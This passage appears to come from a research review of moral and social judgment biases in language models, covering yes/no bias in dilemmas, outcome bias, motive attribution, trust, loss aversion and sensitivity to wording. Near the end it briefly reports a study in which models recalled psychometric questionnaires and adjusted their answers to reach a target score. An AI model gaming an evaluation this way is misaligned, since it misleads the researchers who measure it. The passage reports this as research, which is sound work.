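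The benchmark's dilemmas are also unusually contentious. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer as five kinds of moral philosopher, and kept a dilemma only if at least two of the five consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The eight models recommended inaction both times in about 30% of the dilemmas that passed this filter, and in about 12% of a random sample of those that failed it.

### The no-bias in newer models

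Some recent models still have a strong bias toward answering "no", and others have almost none. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 20 moral dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, testing most of the models at several levels of reasoning. Huang compared how likely a model was to endorse the same course of action when doing so meant answering "yes" and when it meant answering "no".

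When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered without reasoning, its probability of endorsing a course of action was 0.91 lower if "yes" meant endorsement than if "no" did. The wording of the question nearly reversed the model's answers, though Huang notes that some of the planned sets of answers were incomplete. The model's tendency to answer "no" accounted for 0.70 of the difference, and the order of the two options accounted for the other 0.21. When the model reasoned before answering, the difference shrank by 0.70.

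GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a difference of 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model favoured whichever answer affirmed the proposition, by 0.42. Comparing "yes" and "no" answers could not have revealed this, because "yes" always affirms. This newer model leaned toward agreement, so the bias toward "no" that Cheung and colleagues found in models from 2024 isn't common to all language models.

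In Huang's data, wording had the most effect on dilemmas where a model's two options were nearly tied, and little effect where the model clearly favored one. This fits the higher rates that Lee and colleagues found in contentious dilemmas. It is a problem for people who want advice, since they presumably ask for it when a decision is close.

### Bad luck

Two friends drive home equally drunk. One hits a pedestrian and the other gets home safely. People often judge the first driver more harshly, although both took the same risk. Almeida and colleagues use this example to introduce two experiments by Markus Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń on outcomes and legal responsibility. Almeida's team repeated both experiments with its four models from 2023.

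In one experiment, people read about an agent's conduct and estimated how likely it was to cause harm. Some then learned that the harm had occurred, and others that it hadn't. Both groups rated the probability of harm again, along with how much reason the agent had had to expect it, how reckless and negligent the agent had been, and how much blame and punishment the agent deserved. The groups' initial estimates were similar, so the outcome probably caused any later difference between them.

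Among people, the bad outcome raised every rating except recklessness, and the largest effect was 0.83 standard deviations. In GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, it raised all six ratings, by 1.43 to 5.97 standard deviations. Gemini Pro showed a difference only in the two ratings of probability and expectation, but only 28 of its 100 runs gave usable answers.

The models' effects are exaggerated partly because their responses vary less than people's. The typical standard deviation within a condition was 0.88 for models and 1.62 for people. This difference alone would inflate an effect of 0.83 to about 1.5, which could account for the smallest effects in the models but probably not for effects of 5 or more.

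Llama 2's results are also less trustworthy than the other two models' because its estimates differed between the two conditions by 0.60 standard deviations before it was told the outcome, when the conditions should have been indistinguishable.

An outcome can reasonably affect some judgments. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that some conduct carries a 10% or a 50% risk of harm, and so puts the risk at 30%. If harm follows, the observer should raise the estimate to about 43%, and if it doesn't, lower it to about 24%. But the outcome cannot change what the agent had reason to expect at the time, and Claude 2.1's largest effect (5.97) was on that question.

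In the other experiment, each participant saw both outcomes side by side. Their ratings of probability, expectation, recklessness and negligence differed only slightly between the outcomes, but their ratings of blame and punishment still differed more. People who can compare the two cases seem to mostly agree that the agents were equally at fault but still blame the unlucky one more.

GPT-4 showed an exaggerated version of this pattern. It put the probability of harm at 50% for both outcomes in all 99 usable runs, and none of its first four ratings differed detectably between outcomes. But it assigned far more blame and punishment when harm occurred. Claude 2.1 also shifted toward this pattern. The effect of the outcome on its negligence ratings fell from 5.77 standard deviations in the first experiment to 1.73, while the effect on blame rose from 4.47 to 6.37. In Llama 2, seeing both outcomes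 increased nearly all the effects. Gemini Pro showed no reliable difference in any rating, but only 27 of its runs were usable.

Most of these models assign more blame for the same conduct when the outcome is bad, and the increase is larger than in people. GPT-4 also reproduced the human distinction between fault and blame, which a model reacting only to the word "injured" would not have done.

### The doctor who reports a fraud

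Keeping quiet about wrongdoing is also an omission. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Xiaoyan Wu and Jean-Claude Dreher used a story about a hospital doctor, Dr Bauer, who learns that a colleague has billed a health insurer for services that patients never received. Dr Bauer either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper.

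Respondents rated Dr Bauer on 16 character traits, such as honesty and loyalty, and on 12 possible motives, all on a six-point scale. The motives formed four groups: duty, helping others, self-interest, and hostility (a wish to harm or humiliate somebody), which Wu and Dreher call "competitive". The human answers came from two samples in an earlier study by Franziska Brotzeller and colleagues. One sample of 125 people read that the fraud had just happened in their own team, while another of 742 read that they had heard about it some time afterwards.

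The models ranked the four courses of action much as people did. Their average character ratings for the four correlated with those of the smaller sample at between 0.90 and 0.95. But a high correlation is easy to obtain with only four averages, and it doesn't reflect the size of the differences. Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.92 even though it gave almost the same character rating to the doctor who kept quiet (4.09) and the one who went to the newspaper (4.08). People rated the second doctor clearly higher (3.38 against 2.70).

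The mismatch is larger for motives. This table shows how much each average rating changed when the doctor reported the fraud in any of the three ways instead of keeping quiet. It uses the story that the smaller sample read.

| Rating | People | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | +1.23 | +2.27 | +2.61 | +2.21 | +1.12 | +0.62 |
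| Duty | +2.55 | +3.62 | +3.93 | +4.95 | +1.74 | +0.62 |
| Helping others | −0.01 | +2.60 | +3.52 | +2.15 | +1.74 | +0.65 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −0.73 | −3.07 | −2.76 | −1.06 | −0.31 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.15 | −0.38 | +0.49 | −0.20 | +0.26 |

People thought a doctor who reported the fraud had a stronger sense of duty but no greater wish to help others, and they suspected the doctor of more hostility. Every model rated the doctor's wish to help as greater, and none matched the rise in suspected hostility.

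People gave Dr Bauer the same average rating for wanting to "help others" (3.24) whether the doctor reported or kept quiet. DeepSeek-V3 gave the silent doctor a similar rating (3.10) but gave the reporting doctor about 4.8. The questionnaire didn't specify who "others" were, so people may have counted keeping quiet as helping the colleague, while the models may have interpreted "others" as patients or the public. A question that named the beneficiary would show whether models and people judge the doctor's motives differently or only interpret the question differently.

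The result for hostility is clearer, but the average difference of 0.66 comes mostly from people's suspicion of the doctor who goes to the newspaper. They rated the doctor's hostility at 2.06 for silence, 1.98 for a report to the compliance department, 2.50 for a report to the authorities and 3.68 for the newspaper. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B also mainly suspected the doctor who went to the newspaper, rating that doctor 1.12 and 1.08 points more hostile than the silent one, about two-thirds of the human difference of 1.62. When the models read the larger sample's version, Gemini's difference was almost unchanged at 1.15, but Llama's shrank to 0.20. The other three models hardly distinguished the newspaper from silence in either version.

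People also rated the doctor's character lower when they saw more hostility, by about 0.14 for each extra point with the other motives held constant. In most of the models this link was weaker or absent, partly because they rarely rated the doctor as hostile. DeepSeek-V3's average hostility ratings all lay between 1.08 and 1.42, which left little variation to relate to its character ratings. The results for Gemini are inconsistent. Its difference from people just missed significance in the full data (p = 0.051) but was significant in all 300 smaller subsamples, even though smaller samples should detect a difference less often.

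Wu and Dreher also checked whether the models reproduced the difference between the two human samples. People in the larger sample rated the duty motive 0.34 points lower, but the models' ratings changed by no more than 0.07. The human samples differed in age and recruitment as well as in what they read, so something other than hearing about the fraud second-hand may have lowered the rating. The models' result is less ambiguous, because each run had a persona with an age, a gender and a student status, and a 16-year difference in age changed the motive ratings by 0.22 points at most. Personas did little to make the models' answers vary as people's do, as with the trolley question that Park and colleagues put to an older model.

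GPT-4o was tested both in this study and in that of Cheung and colleagues, where it strongly preferred inaction when giving advice. Here, it rated the character of the doctor who acted 2.27 points higher than that of the doctor who stayed silent, compared with a difference of 1.23 points for people. It also rated the silent doctor slightly lower than people did (2.53 against 2.70). The comparison between the studies is loose, since the stories differ and one study asked for a decision while the other asked for ratings of a person. Still, a preference for inaction in a model's advice is not good evidence that the model will excuse other people's omissions.

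### Victims and prestige

Bad luck can also make a person seem more moral. People tend to judge the victim of a wrong as more moral than an otherwise identical person who was not wronged, which psychologists call the virtuous victim effect. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested this effect on five models from 2025 with a story about Lucia, a student who lends a classmate her iPad. Lucia behaves the same way in both versions of the story, but the classmate returns the iPad in one and breaks it in the other.

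In a comparable human experiment, being the victim raised a person's moral rating by about 0.5 points on a nine-point scale. In the models, the increase averaged about 1.1 points and ranged from 0.5 (DeepSeek V3.1) to 1.9 (Gemini 2.5 Flash). As with the effect of bad outcomes on blame, the models respond more strongly than people do to something the person being judged can't control.

People give less of this moral credit to a victim of sexual assault if she had at first consented to intimacy. The reduction is 0.9 points in Liu's human benchmark. Only two of the five models gave usable ratings for both versions, and both rated the victim at 9.0, the top of the scale, each time. A reduction as large as the human one is therefore unlikely in those two models, but a smaller one can't be ruled out, and the other three models remain untested.

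Liu also varied prestige while holding the rest of a legal case constant. DeepSeek V3.1 gave a doctor who stole from patients a sentence about 13 months longer than it gave a receptionist, compared with 8 months longer in a human study. Three other models gave the two defendants sentences within about 3 months of each other, with differences in both directions. When an expert witness came from Yale rather than Ohio State, the models' ratings of the likelihood of a death sentence fell by 0.1 to 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.5 points in the human benchmark. Liu calls all of these halo effects, in which one good trait improves unrelated judgments, but DeepSeek V3.1 treated the more prestigious defendant more harshly.

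Small differences between people and models mean little here because the human figures came from other stories and, in one case, from real court awards. Each model figure is an average of only ten runs, which is unreliable when the answers vary as widely as some of these did. In a discrimination case, Gemini 2.5 Flash awarded an average of $74.5 million against a prestigious company and $24.3 million against an ordinary one, which appeared to match the human tendency to make the prestigious company pay about three times as much. But one of its awards was $325 million. That award must have been against the prestigious company, since it would have pushed the ordinary company's average above $24.3 million on its own. Without it, the other nine awards against the prestigious company would average about $47 million, and the ratio would be 1.9, close to that of most of the other models.

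## Does bad information outweigh good when models form impressions and decide whom to trust?

There is little evidence that bad information outweighs good when models form impressions and decide whom to trust, and few researchers have tested this directly. In a 2024 evaluation, GPT-4o gave good and bad traits almost equal weight. A 2026 study reports a tendency toward negative verdicts, but its data seem to show the opposite. When models rated how it would feel to win or lose money, most rated the wins as more intense. None of these tests measured a model's opinion of a person. A 2025 study of trust did, but its design can't separate how much good information raises trust from how much bad information lowers it.

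### Answering "no" and thinking badly of someone

Computer scientists usually use the term "negative bias" for the no-bias that Cheung and colleagues found in moral dilemmas, a tendency to answer "no". This is different from negativity bias, but the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a model reads that Anna returned a lost wallet and lied to a friend. If it answers "no" in 70% of runs when asked whether it would trust her with a house key, the lie seems to outweigh the returned wallet. But if it also answers "no" in 70% of runs when asked whether it would refuse her the key, the two results cancel out and show no distrust of Anna. The no-bias can also hide a negativity bias, because a model that tends to answer "no" will seem forgiving when asked whether Anna deserves blame, however heavily it weighs the lie.

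*Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (2024) describes a bias toward answering "no" to questions that require several steps of reasoning. The models were usually right when they answered "yes", but they answered "no" to many questions when the right answer was "yes". They were also more confident in their "no" answers than in their "yes" answers.

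A model might answer "no" because it rejects the claim or because it favours the word. To find out which, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, put the same factual questions to models in two formats. One asked for "yes" or "no", and the other offered two options with the same meanings. For each format they calculated

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy where "no" is right} - \text{accuracy where "yes" is right},$$

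and they defined the bias as half the difference between the two values of Δ. To take invented numbers, suppose a model gets 90% of the "no" questions and 60% of the "yes" questions right in the first format, and 80% and 75% in the second. The values of Δ are 0.30 and 0.05, and the bias is 0.125. A model that really was too sceptical of the claims would have a large Δ in both formats and a bias near zero.

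In four models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Δ was consistently smaller when the model chose between options. Much of the preference for "no" therefore depended on the answer format.

Song and colleagues sorted the questions by whether each model knew the relevant facts, had them wrong or lacked them, and found that the bias was strongest when the model didn't know the answer. Supplying the relevant text or allowing "I don't know" as an answer generally reduced the bias, while asking the model to reason step by step tended to increase it. But Huang found that reasoning removed most of the influence of wording on Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses to moral dilemmas. The models and tasks differ too much to treat either result as a general rule.

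Stories almost never give a model enough information to judge someone's character. Two deeds don't settle whether Anna is trustworthy, so a "no" may only mean that the story doesn't establish that she is. An experimenter can guard against this by asking both whether she is trustworthy and whether she is untrustworthy, and by offering "can't tell" as an answer.

### Three good traits against three bad ones

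*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly how models weigh good and bad facts. It measured 30 biases, including negativity bias, in 20 models. Newer models have since replaced all 20.

Each test describes three good and three bad aspects of something a manager has to assess, and the model chooses which group carries more weight. A second version turns every aspect into its opposite. For example, a software supplier might be cheap, fast and popular but have poor support, weak security and a rigid contract. In the second version, the supplier is expensive, slow and unpopular but has good support, strong security and a flexible contract. A model that gives more weight to security than to price will choose the bad group in the first version and the good group in the second, so its answers will cancel out. A model shows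 negativity bias only if it gives the bad group more weight in both versions.

The scores run from −1 to 1, and GPT-4o averaged 0.04 over about a thousand such tests. It scored 0.60 for anchoring (being drawn toward a number mentioned earlier) and 0.48 for framing (judging a 90% success rate more favourably than a 10% failure rate). The paper's chart appears to rank biases by their average score across all models. Negativity is sixteenth, some way below a bias that averaged 0.24, so the typical model probably had at most a modest negativity bias.

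This is the closest to a direct test, but it is limited evidence about impressions of people because the model assesses a thing rather than a person. The model also states which group matters more, whereas Riskey and Birnbaum inferred the weight of each deed from changes in people's overall ratings. A model could call the two groups equally important and still lower its rating sharply after one bad fact. An average near zero could also result from opposite preferences that cancel out, with the bad group mattering more in some scenarios and the good group in others.

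A larger evaluation, *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), tested 45 models on 220 scenarios written by psychologists, but negativity bias doesn't seem to be among the eight biases it examined.

### What a run of bad verdicts does to the next one

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a model that has just rejected several pieces of work judges the next one more harshly. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, were asked whether computer code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. They judged each of 63 items either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% "no" in a negative history, 90% "yes" in a positive history and evenly split in a balanced history.

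The negative histories changed the probability of an answer by 0.169 on average, compared with 0.111 for the positive histories, a ratio of 1.52. Temkit concludes that negative history has a stronger effect, and that even a balanced history makes models more likely to answer "no".

But these averages don't show the direction of the change, and the paper's other figures suggest that the models moved toward "yes". Temkit's score is the probability of a target answer with the history minus its probability without it. The target is "no" for negative and balanced histories and "yes" for positive ones, so a negative score after a negative history means "no" became less likely.

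| Earlier answers | Target answer | Average score | Implied change in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
| Balanced | "no" | −0.101 | +10.1 points |
| Mostly "yes" | "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points |

(The last column follows from the definition of the score.)

Other results in the paper support this reading. With no history, GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" a probability of 0.13 on the code questions, and both the negative and the positive histories raised it. Its score of −0.30 on the same questions after a balanced history can't be a shift toward "no", because "no" was already at about 0.87 and could rise by only 0.13. Temkit also lists five comments, including one that called an idea the dumbest its writer had ever heard. The model rejected all five in all ten runs without a history and accepted them in all ten after a mostly negative one.

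So a run of rejections seems to have made these models more lenient. The ratio of 1.52 reflects a difference in the size of the shifts, but it isn't evidence of negativity bias. Compared with the balanced history, the positive history had the larger effect, lowering "yes" answers by 4.8 points, while the negative history raised them by 1.2. These figures are rough, since Temkit warns that the averages for different histories don't cover quite the same items.

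Contrast could explain part of the pattern. The negative histories contained work that really was bad, such as code with obvious security holes, which may have made a mediocre item look acceptable. But contrast doesn't explain why a balanced history raised "yes" answers almost as much. Most of the shift depended on the model having already made judgments, not just on the conversation's length. When Temkit replaced the earlier judgments with 50 factual questions, such as the capital of France, GPT-4.1 Nano's score shrank from −0.30 to −0.05 and Llama 3.2 3B's from −0.45 to −0.18.

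Temkit also asked whether the code should be rejected instead of whether it was ready, so that rejecting it meant answering "yes". This is the right comparison for distinguishing a bias toward answering "no" from a harsher standard, but with only 21 items per model, the difference between negative and positive histories was not statistically detectable under either wording.

Even if the direction of the effect were settled, the study would not test negativity bias in impressions, because it varied the verdicts on other items rather than the facts about the item being judged. It did find that conversation history changed the most common answer in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. The average score was about three times as large for items on which the model was most uncertain as for those it always answered the same way. Models are likely to be uncertain about a person who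 has done both good and bad things, so a test of negativity bias should present each description in a new conversation.

### Gains felt more strongly than losses

People usually give a loss more weight than an equal gain when they make choices, and many psychologists think this loss aversion is related to negativity bias. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to 50. They don't treat the answers as evidence that models feel anything.

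They fitted a curve to the ratings of each simulated participant. In a simple version, the strength of the rating for an amount $x$ is

$$v(x) = \beta x^{\rho},$$

with one value of β for gains and another for losses. The exponent ρ sets how quickly the feeling grows with the amount. At 0.2, which is typical of some of these models, doubling the sum raises the rating by only 15%. The usual human estimate, which comes from choices, is 0.88, and there doubling the sum raises the value by 84%.

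When the models rated each outcome in a separate prompt, β was larger for gains than for losses in eight of the nine post-trained models. The gap was largest in Gemini 3 Flash, which rated gains of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale but losses of the same size only about halfway to the bottom. The exception, Llama 3.1 70B, rated small losses as more intense than small gains, but larger gains as more intense than larger losses. People doing the same task rate gains and losses as about equally intense, so most of the models differed from people in the direction opposite to negativity bias. The one base model in the study also favoured gains, but Marks and Vollberg call this result preliminary.

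The asymmetry depended heavily on how the prompts presented the outcomes. When Marks and Vollberg put all the outcomes into one prompt for two of the models, the ratings became almost proportional to the amounts. GPT-5 Nano no longer favoured gains, and Kimi K2.5 slightly favoured losses. Loss aversion was weak and inconsistent in choices between a sure sum and a gamble, which require a model to compare outcomes. The estimated weight of a loss relative to an equal gain ranged from 0.88 to 1.59 across the models, compared with about 2 in people.

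GPT-4o's score of 0.62 for loss aversion in the evaluation by Malberg and colleagues seems to contradict this, but their test doesn't isolate loss aversion. It offers a choice between a sure gain of $a$ and a gamble with an even chance of winning $\lambda a$ or losing $a$, where $\lambda$ is greater than 2. The gamble is worth $(\lambda - 1)a/2$ on average. When $\lambda$ is below 3, this is less than $a$, so a model that maximised its average winnings would take the sure gain. When $\lambda$ is above 3, a dislike of risk would be enough to produce the same choice.

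The study by Marks and Vollberg did not involve judging people, and a model could rate winning £10 as more intense than losing it while still letting one theft outweigh ten favours when judging someone. But presentation probably matters in judgments of people too. An asymmetry that appears when a model rates each deed separately may disappear when it sees the deeds together.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect models to view people favourably. *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that good information about people tends to be alike, while bad information is more varied. For example, a businessman's donations, gala appearances and support for the arts have more in common than poor working conditions in his factories, tax evasion and dubious political opinions. A model that has learned which words go together would then form a more coherent picture from the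 good facts and lean toward it, obscuring the bad ones.

This is a prediction, not an experimental result. It is also compatible with negativity bias, which concerns how much one bad fact changes an impression. A model could form a generous opinion of an ambiguous person and still abandon it quickly.

### Whom models trust

Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, compared five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with human participants. Each respondent either rated a senior manager or decided how much to lend to a business owner, how much to donate to someone founding a charity, how many days to travel with a guide, or how many hours to leave children with a babysitter. The descriptions varied the person's competence, benevolence (whether they mean well by others) and integrity, as well as their age, gender and religion.

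Both people and models trusted the better person more, but the models reacted more strongly. In the manager story, each of the three traits changed the models' average score more than twice as much as people's. High competence raised the score by 3.58 points over low competence for models, and by 1.57 points for people. The differences were 3.29 and 1.49 for benevolence, and 3.22 and 1.28 for integrity.

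A simple equation based on the three traits also predicted the models' decisions much better than people's, especially when money was involved. People who rated a manager as more competent also tended to rate that manager as kinder and more honest. The models distinguished more between the traits, so their ratings fit the standard three-part theory of trust better than people's did. One possible reason is that the descriptions came from that theory and the models followed the text closely.

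Models and people differed most on benevolence. Most models treated it as a reason for trust in most scenarios, while people relied much more on competence and integrity. In some financial decisions, both models and people gave less to the more benevolent person after adjustment for the other two traits. The models also disagreed with one another about loans and donations, with some treating benevolence as a strong advantage and others as a liability.

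This resembles the results for the doctor who reported a colleague's fraud, where every model inferred a greater wish to help others and people did not. In both studies, the models seem readier than people to accept signs of kindness as genuine. If this tendency is general, it works against a negativity bias, at least for this trait. The models' trust also depended on facts unrelated to conduct. Some consistently favoured older and male loan applicants, while such effects were weaker and less consistent among the human participants.

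These results don't show whether trust is easier to lose than to gain, because the study compares only high and low levels of each trait. It would also need a description that leaves the trait out. If a manager of unstated competence scored closer to the highly competent manager than to the incompetent one, most of the 3.58-point gap between those two would be trust lost through bad information. A score closer to the incompetent manager's would mean that most of the gap was trust gained through good information.

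The same problem affects work on models' internal activity. Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026), in *Do You Trust Me?*, trained simple classifiers on the activity of three small models as they processed accounts of purchases that readers had rated for trustworthiness. The best classifiers distinguished more trusted from less trusted accounts with 62% to 67% accuracy. This suggests that the models' activity reflects something related to trust, but the comparison is again between high and low trust.

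A repeated trust game can measure gains and losses of trust separately. In each round, the model decides how much money to send to a partner, who receives a multiple of that amount and either returns a share or keeps everything. An experimenter who scripts the partner can compare how much the amount sent falls after one betrayal with how much it rises after one fair return, and can count the fair returns needed to restore the earlier amount. Lerman and Dover say that earlier research on models' trust in people relied mainly on games, which they consider too narrow to show how trust forms in realistic situations. A narrow game is useful for this question, though, because it measures each change in trust as an amount of money.

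A sharp drop in trust after a betrayal would not by itself show a negativity bias, because a betrayal may be stronger evidence of whether someone is trustworthy than a fair return is.

### Does the weight follow the evidence?

It is still unclear whether a model gives bad acts more weight because they are bad or because they reveal more about a person. Skowronski and Carlston separated these explanations in people by comparing judgments of morality with judgments of ability. Nobody seems to have published such a test on a language model, although one may exist under another name.

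The test would need honest, dishonest, clever and foolish acts. Human judges would first rate each act on its own, so that the experimenter could pair good and bad acts that are equally far from neutral. The model would then rate a person from a neutral description and, in a new conversation, from the same description with one act added. The difference between the two ratings would measure the act's effect.

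| If the model gives more weight to | Larger change for morality | Larger change for ability |
|---|---|---|
| bad information as such | dishonest act | foolish act |
| more revealing information | dishonest act | clever act |
| good information as such | honest act | clever act |

The ability column matters most, because a test of morality alone can't distinguish the first two rows.

An ordinary rating scale could produce a false result. If a model rates a neutral person 5.5 out of 7, a good act can raise the rating by 1.5 points at most and a bad act can lower it by 4.5. The model would appear to have a negativity bias simply because its starting point was generous. One solution is to ask for the probability that the person is honest and to measure the change in log-odds,

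$$s = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0},$$

where $p_0$ is the probability before the act and $p_1$ the probability after it. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit. Asking half the time for the probability that the person is *dishonest* would reveal any general preference for low or high numbers.

The experimenter can also compare this measure with what the evidence justifies. In separate prompts, the experimenter asks how likely an honest person and a dishonest person would be to perform the act. By Bayes' rule, $s$ should equal the natural logarithm of the ratio of those two probabilities.

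Suppose a model estimates that 5% of honest people and 50% of dishonest people would keep a lost wallet. If it starts from even odds that someone is honest, learning that they kept the wallet should lower that probability to about 9%, a change of 2.3 in log-odds. Learning that they returned it should raise the probability to about 66%, a change of 0.64. A model that gave these answers would be unbiased, even though it reacted more than three times as strongly to the bad act. If it instead lowered the probability to 3%, the change would be about 3.5, and its own estimates wouldn't justify the extra 1.2.

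Those estimates could also be biased. A model that underestimates how often honest people lie will treat a lie as more damning than it is, even though its answers obey Bayes' rule. To detect this bias, the experimenter would have to compare the estimates with records of how people actually behave. Those records exist for some acts, such as returning lost wallets, but not for most.

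## How much do the results depend on the model, the wording and memory of published studies?

The results depend on all three, so one model's answers to one published story are weak evidence about language models in general. Some models from 2023 matched people's answers about equally often, but their answers depended on different features of the stories. In a 2025 study, four models' answers matched people's almost perfectly on 30 familiar scenarios but diverged when a few changed words altered the meaning. The influence of memory is harder to measure, but a model that has learned both the chairman story and its usual answer could reproduce the asymmetry without judging the story.

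### Equal agreement, different weights

For *MoCa* (2023), Nie, Zhang and colleagues collected 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers. Of these, 144 are about whether someone or something caused an outcome, and 62 are about whether an act was morally permissible. Twenty-five people answered yes or no to each story. Two experts coded the stories for factors that earlier research had linked to people's judgments, such as whether somebody broke a norm, whether they acted or failed to act, and whether a harm was a means to the good outcome or a side effect. The models tested ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and all are now obsolete.

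To measure overall agreement, the researchers sorted answers into "yes", "no" and "ambiguous", where "ambiguous" meant that 40% to 60% of people had said yes. Claude-v1 agreed with people on 36.1% of the causal stories and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 35.4%. On the moral stories they scored 37.1% and 40.3%, with margins of error of about 9 points. GPT-4 did best, with 43.1% on the causal stories and 41.9% on the moral ones. People's answers were ambiguous for 29 of the 62 moral stories, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 47% on the moral stories, more than any of the models.

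An overall score also doesn't show why a model agrees with people. Nie and colleagues therefore estimated how much each factor changed the answers. For inevitable harm, for example, the estimate is

$$\Delta = \text{average } P(\text{yes})_{\text{harm inevitable}} - \text{average } P(\text{yes})_{\text{harm avoidable}}.$$

A value of zero means that the factor makes no difference on average, and a value of 1 means that it settles the answer.

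Two models can match people's moral judgments equally well for different reasons. Suppose, for example, that people permit a harm only if it was inevitable and nobody used physical force. One model permits any inevitable harm, and another permits any harm done without force. Across four stories that cover every combination of the two factors, each model matches people on three.

| Respondent | Agreement with people | Weight of inevitability | Weight of not using force |
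|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model that considers only inevitability | 3 of 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Model that considers only force | 3 of 4 | 0 | 1 |

Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo differed in which human tendencies they matched. People more readily name a broken rule as the cause of an outcome than a merely unusual event. Claude-v1 showed the same tendency, while GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the opposite one. In the moral stories, Claude-v1, like people, leaned toward permitting acts that also saved the person acting, while GPT-3.5 Turbo leaned toward acts that benefited only others. But GPT-3.5 Turbo was closer to people on physical force, and was less willing to permit a harm that involved it.

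The estimates are rough, and many of their confidence intervals include zero. They come from comparing stories that differ in many ways besides the factor in question. If stories about inevitable harm also tended to involve no physical force, for example, the estimate for one factor would include some of the effect of the other. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their selection of stories may have biased the results.

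None of the models clearly preferred harm as a side effect to harm as a means, although people generally do. At least one of them may not have recognised the distinction. When the researchers asked an earlier GPT-3.5 model to label which kind of harm a passage described, it was right 57.9% of the time, less than the 62.5% it would have scored by always choosing the more common label.

### A few changed words

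A model can also match people's judgments of a set of stories but not their judgments of altered versions. In an earlier study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) rewrote 30 of those scenarios to change their meaning while keeping most of the words. In one case they changed a single letter, so that a person who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him".

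The study's 374 American participants each rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets ten times. One of them, Centaur, is Llama 3.1 70B further trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments.

| Respondent | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Correlation between own original and reworded ratings | Average change in rating |
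|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |

People approved of campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.60) and disapproved of campaigning to release *rightfully* convicted ones (−1.35). GPT-4o mini rated the two campaigns almost the same, at 3.86 and 3.81. When trapping stray cats was changed to trapping rats, its rating rose, but less than people's did. The model's rating went from −3.96 to −1.59 and stayed negative, while people's went from −2.78 to 1.24.

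The models' near-perfect correlations with human ratings on the original scenarios show little more than that the models could tell good acts from bad ones. People rated 16 of these scenarios as clearly good, with averages between 2.4 and 3.4, and the other 14 as clearly bad, with averages between −2.0 and −3.5. A rater who gave every good scenario the same positive score and every bad one the same negative score would also have reached a correlation of 0.99.

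People's ratings of the original scenarios had a correlation of 0.54 with people's ratings of the reworded ones. GPT-4o mini's correlation of 0.53 with people on the reworded scenarios is therefore about what a rater would get by matching people's ratings of the originals and ignoring every change. Llama and Centaur did somewhat better, and their similar results suggest that Centaur's training on human responses made no difference here.

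Some of the reworded scenarios are bizarre, such as closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito, and people disagreed about them more. But nearly 190 people rated each version, so the human averages are accurate to within about 0.3 points, and noise can't explain the gap. A model might also treat "shave" as a misprint for "shame", although the prompt warned that surprising words were not errors, and nothing in the scenario about rightfully convicted prisoners looks like a misprint. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and the results may not hold for newer models that reason before answering.

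Some changes of wording affect models' verdicts more than others. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) kept the moral conflict the same but varied how the story was told and how the question was asked. The verdicts of four models were fairly stable under superficial changes but shifted a lot when the narrator's point of view changed, even though the facts stayed the same. Models can also keep the same verdict when the facts change.

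### When the answer is in the training text

Results from famous vignettes are especially hard to interpret because articles, textbooks and lecture notes repeat both the story and the finding. A model that calls the chairman's harm intentional may be responding to the story as it would to a new one, or repeating an answer that often follows this story in its training text. It may also have identified the experiment and be answering as a participant is supposed to. The perfect split that three models produced in 2023 fits all three explanations.

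*Machine Psychology* (2023) criticised researchers for giving models published tests without changing the wording. Later evidence supports the concern, at least for questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models and four widely used questionnaires. The models could recall the questions, apply the scoring rules and adjust their answers to reach a target score.

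Experimenters have several ways to check for memory, and none is conclusive by itself.

| Check | Result that suggests memory | Other explanations and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Write new stories with the same structure | The asymmetry shrinks or disappears | The new stories may have a weaker effect on people too |
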